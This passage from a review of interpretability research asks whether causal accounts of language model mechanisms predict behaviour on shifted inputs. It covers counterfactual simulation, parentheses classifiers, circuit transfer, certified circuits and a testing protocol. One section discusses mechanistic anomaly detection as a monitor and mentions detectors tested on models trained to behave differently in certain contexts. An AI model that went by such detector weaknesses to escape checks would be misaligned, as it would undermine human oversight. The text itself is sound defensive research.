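Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known mechanism could predict which of a model's answers are right after the prompts change. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, needs a causal account from earlier research and a set of verified prompts that the model answers correctly. In their account of the Mary-and-John task, the model works out whether the name it needs came first or second, and then gives the name in that position. The method has four steps:

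1. Find where the model stores the position, by searching for directions in the activations that can be swapped between verified prompts with the effect the account predicts.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the activations along those directions.
3. Run a verified prompt with the recorded values in place of its own. If the values mean "first", the model should now give the first name in the verified prompt.
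4. Repeat with other verified prompts and calculate the share of swaps that worked.

With k verified prompts, the score is

(1/k) Σᵢ 1[answer to prompt i after the swap = answer the account predicts],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If eight of ten swaps work, the score is 0.8. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the position in the usual way on the new prompt, so its answer is less likely to be right.

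Huang and colleagues tried this on five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides the Mary-and-John task, the model had to judge whether a price fell within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. The table gives AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) for six of the ten shifts.

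| Task | Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Best score from output probabilities | Probe on the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Chinese names | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Price range | Different currency symbol | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Country of a city | Worked examples all from one country | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MMLU | Extra option claiming that A is correct | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
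| Harry Potter | Longer passages | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its AUROC also fell less as the shift grew. In the country task, the model's accuracy fell from 89% when the worked examples were all from Vietnam to 72% when they were all from Suriname. The best AUROC from output probabilities fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

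The near-perfect result with Chinese names may be less impressive than it looks. To know which answer a swap should produce, the researchers infer the position either from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it. Inferring it from the prompt amounts to knowing the right answer, which a monitor in deployment would not know.

Counterfactual simulation was weakest on MMLU. On ordinary questions it scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 from output probabilities, and its lead on questions with the extra option was small. MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only their multiple-choice format, so the causal account covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out which option is right. If the model gets the wrong answer, it can still select that option by the usual mechanism, and the check will not flag the error.

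The overall advantage comes partly from the swapping method and partly from knowing which parts of the network to examine. The researchers also fitted ordinary probes to predict correctness from different places in the network. Averaged over the ten shifts, these probes scored 0.78 on the variables in the causal account, 0.71 on the last token of the prompt, and 0.68 on background activations outside the account. Knowing the causal variables therefore helped even without swapping, although in two of the tasks those variables were already at the last token.

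These results cover only changes in wording, language and examples. Huang and colleagues kept the task itself the same, so the causal account still described the right way to solve it. Each swap also puts a value from the new prompt into a verified prompt, which shows what the value does among the verified prompt's other activations, but not what it would do among those of the new prompt. The method can therefore predict that an answer is wrong, but it does not show that the effect of a steering vector or an ablation will carry over to the new prompt.

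### Parentheses classifiers that agree only on the test

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a case where test accuracy is almost no help in predicting behaviour on other inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. One possible rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and a second also requires them to nest properly. Both rules fit the training and test data equally well, because every string satisfied both or neither. The new strings, such as ")(", satisfied only the first rule.

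All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on the test. On the new strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Most of the others fell in between.

The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the models processed ordinary test strings. A string breaks the rule at any position where more parentheses have closed than opened. Some attention heads reliably gave these positions more attention than other positions, or reliably gave them less. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

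Li and colleagues also tested whether making this prediction required looking inside the models. The table shows AUROC scores for predicting which models belong to the nesting group, using only information available before seeing the new strings.

| Basis for the prediction | Other models trained with familiar settings | Models trained with an unseen combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
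| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen models trained in the same way, the number of layers and other training settings predicted the rule better than the attention heads did. The attention heads became useful only when the combination of settings was new. A study that tested only the first case and left out the last row would have credited interpretability with information that anyone could read from the training script.

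A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is "does" in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A model that moves the first auxiliary would choose "doesn't" instead. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings could not be used to tell them apart. Whether a model had an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted whether it followed the correct rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

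### When ablation and prediction disagree

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads implement the nesting rule by making every head in the parentheses models attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of nesting-related head then followed the rule less often, as expected. Models with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Replacing attention with its average pattern, or ablating one head at a time, gave the same result.

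This result comes from classifying heads by what they did on the new strings, whereas the predictions used heads classified on test strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads on test strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour, perhaps partly because a quarter of the second type behaved like the first type on the new strings. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing. The researchers therefore call the reversal a "proof of existence" and not a general result.

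The ablation lowered accuracy on the test strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed behaviour substantially on the new ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, though this figure is not very informative because the effects on test strings were too small to vary much. Still, an ablation that does no harm on test inputs is weak evidence that a component is unimportant on other inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on new ones.

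Studying the models only on the test strings would not have suggested how some of them behaved on the new ones. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this shortcut for the test strings, because it gives the wrong answer on half of those that should be rejected. Many one-layer models also seemed to use it for a time during training. The researchers think it comes from a leftover circuit that the finished model suppresses on familiar inputs. They inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not isolate the circuit. If they are right, an account could be complete for the test distribution and still omit the mechanism that determines behaviour outside it.

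Li and colleagues conclude that an interpretation can predict behaviour without being causally correct. This is compatible with Huang's results because the two teams predicted different things. Li's team predicted which rule a model had learned by comparing it with many similar models. An attention head can be a reliable sign of the rule if training tends to produce both together, regardless of what the head does. Huang's team predicted whether one model would answer a particular prompt correctly, and found that the variables in a causal account predicted this better than other activations did.

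Even in Huang's experiments, some early-layer representations that passed the swapping test almost perfectly, and so had a strong causal effect, were poor predictors of errors on new prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

A correlation can therefore, in principle, predict behaviour without causal evidence, but only if someone has checked it in a set of comparable cases. A developer with one large model does not have hundreds of similar models whose behaviour on new inputs is known. Correlations are also unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions. For example, someone who removed the second type of head to make a parentheses model ignore nesting could have made it follow the nesting rule more closely.

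### Circuits on altered prompts

A circuit can also be tested by moving it to new prompts, but its score there needs a standard of comparison. When Rai and colleagues moved a circuit from variant i of a task to variant j, they compared it with a circuit found on j itself:

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

where f is faithfulness, C is a circuit and D is a set of test prompts. They counted a failure only if Δ was larger than the noise floor. To estimate the floor, they drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, measured the difference in the same circuit's faithfulness, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the value that 95% of the differences fell below, and each comparison used the higher of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but it ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. One pair had a floor of about 122 points and had to be left out.

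Testing each circuit on the other's prompts helps to interpret a failure. If the circuit for prompt set A works on set B, but the circuit for B fails on A, then A's mechanism may include B's. Failure both ways is better evidence that the mechanisms differ. Of the seven pairs that failed both ways, four came from the Mary-and-John task. Three of those four involved replacing the names with single letters, which caused a failure in every model tested. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

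A circuit can transfer successfully and still explain the model's behaviour poorly. On passive sentences, GPT-2's circuit for names scored 0.55 and the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.52. The transfer counts as a success because the names circuit did no worse than the other, but both left much of the model's preference unexplained.

The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Repeating the search on different prompts can return a different circuit, and circuits found on two halves of the same variant shared only 58% of their combined connections. Some failures were narrow, such as a shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3, and might disappear if the floor included variation between searches. A shortfall of 53.8 points on questions about different positions in a list, where the floor for the same pair was 5.8, would almost certainly remain.

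An earlier study of the Mary-and-John circuit, by Nainani and colleagues in 2024, was more encouraging. They tested the circuit on prompts designed to make the algorithm researchers had attributed to it fail. The circuit still worked, using the same components with some additional connections. In this case, the components carried over to new inputs better than the description of what they did.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the variation that comes from the search. They repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset used to find the circuit, rerun the search, and keep only components that it selects almost every time. In their main image experiments, they deleted each image with probability 0.6, ran the search 1,000 times, and required a component to be selected more than 95% of the time. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing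 or replacing one image in the dataset would not change the decision to include a component. Larger datasets allow guarantees that cover more changes. The guarantee doesn't cover how the circuit behaves on new inputs.

Whether stable circuits also carry over therefore has to be tested. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits from an image classifier predicted the classifier's behaviour very poorly. They identified 94% of objects correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full classifier, so they must have disagreed with the classifier on at least 87% of the images.

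The test was also easier than ordinary classification. Anani and colleagues evaluated each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would have scored 100%. They also reported the best accuracy over a range of circuit sizes. A more relevant finding is that certified circuits changed less when they repeated the search on most of the shifted datasets, which suggests that the method removes components that depend on the particular examples. To show that the remaining components explain the model on new images, they would need to measure how well the circuit's outputs match the model's, including its mistakes.

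### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Developers could check each input as it arrives instead of trying to show before release that a mechanism will carry over. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, tests whether the mechanism that explains a model's behaviour on trusted inputs also produced its output on the new one. In the parentheses example, a model that normally counts parentheses may reject ")(" because of its first symbol. The output looks ordinary, but a detector that recognised the change of mechanism could flag it even if nobody had predicted the shortcut.

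A good detector would flag any input that triggers a different mechanism from the one found in testing, even if the input looks ordinary. It would not flag a prompt just for being unusual, such as one in a rare language that is unlike anything in the test but still goes through the familiar mechanism. The detector would restrict the finding to inputs where the mechanism still applies and pass the rest to a person or another safeguard.

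Huang's counterfactual simulation has much the same form, although Huang and colleagues don't use the name. It checks one input at a time and needs examples of correct behaviour but not of failure. Its AUROC of 0.77 to 1.00 on the shifts in the table is encouraging for tasks where researchers already know the mechanism. In 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose reported more mixed results with detectors that don't need a mechanistic account. They used language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

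Whether a mechanism is familiar doesn't determine whether its answer is right, as the MMLU results showed. Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute. If the model generates N tokens and the researcher uses K verified prompts, the simulation needs about N × K passes through the network, while a probe needs at most N. A company could reserve the simulation for outputs where a mistake would have serious consequences.

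Deciding what counts as the same mechanism is also difficult. Rai and colleagues cluster prompts that seem to use similar computations, but they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which a detector would need if the clusters were to serve as its set of known mechanisms. A detector with too strict a threshold for a match will flag harmless variation in wording, while too loose a threshold could let a leftover circuit take over undetected.

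### A protocol for testing a finding

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They compare four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and judge that none yet meets all three standards.

Before running the model on the new inputs, the researcher should write down a numerical prediction, such as "ablating these heads will lower accuracy on French prompts by 30 to 40 percentage points", and the size of error that would count as a failure. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any result afterwards. A prediction like "the circuit should still matter in other languages" is too vague to test because almost any result would fit it.

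The new inputs should vary the features most likely to change the effect, first one at a time and then in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating the copying heads in the box task lowers accuracy by 60 points on questions about the first item and by 20 on questions about the eighth. In the test, 90% of questions are about the first item and the rest are about the eighth, so the average drop is 56 points. According to the causal account, the drop depends only on the item's position. The table compares the predictions of this account with the prediction that the test average will hold everywhere.

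| New prompts | Drop predicted by the account | Drop predicted from the test average |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical formulas in place of nouns, same mix of positions | 56 | 56 |
| Ordinary nouns, half the questions about each item | 40 | 56 |
| Chemical formulas, half the questions about each item | 40 | 56 |

The first set of prompts could show that the account is wrong, but a drop of 56 points would not favour it over the test average. The second set could distinguish the account from the average. The third also tests whether position screens off the change in vocabulary, which is assumed when position is treated as an S-admissible variable. If the drop on the third set is 25 points, position isn't an adequate summary of the input, even if the account correctly predicted the result on the second.

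Every prediction also needs a baseline that uses no mechanistic explanation. If the claim is about behaviour, the baseline should use only inputs, outputs and training settings. Li and colleagues found that such a baseline could beat evidence from the model's internals, and in Huang's experiments the model's output probabilities sometimes did. If the claim is about the effect of an intervention, the baseline can be the average effect measured in the test, either overall or broken down by simple features of the input. The baseline should have access to the same data as the mechanistic prediction, or the comparison will be unfair.

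Researchers should hold out whole kinds of input for testing, as Kramár and colleagues did with long prompts for the Gemini probes. They should also hold out whole kinds of model, because Li's training-settings baseline looked excellent until the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of settings.

The score for a circuit or simplified model should measure its agreement with the full model, including on inputs the full model gets wrong. The noise floor should come from repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the circuit. Results should appear separately for each kind of input, because an average over ten kinds can hide one on which the account fails completely.

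When a prediction fails, the researcher will usually revise the account, perhaps by adding a variable that explains the surprising result. The inputs that prompted the revision are no longer an independent test, so the researcher needs to make new predictions on inputs that weren't used in the revision.
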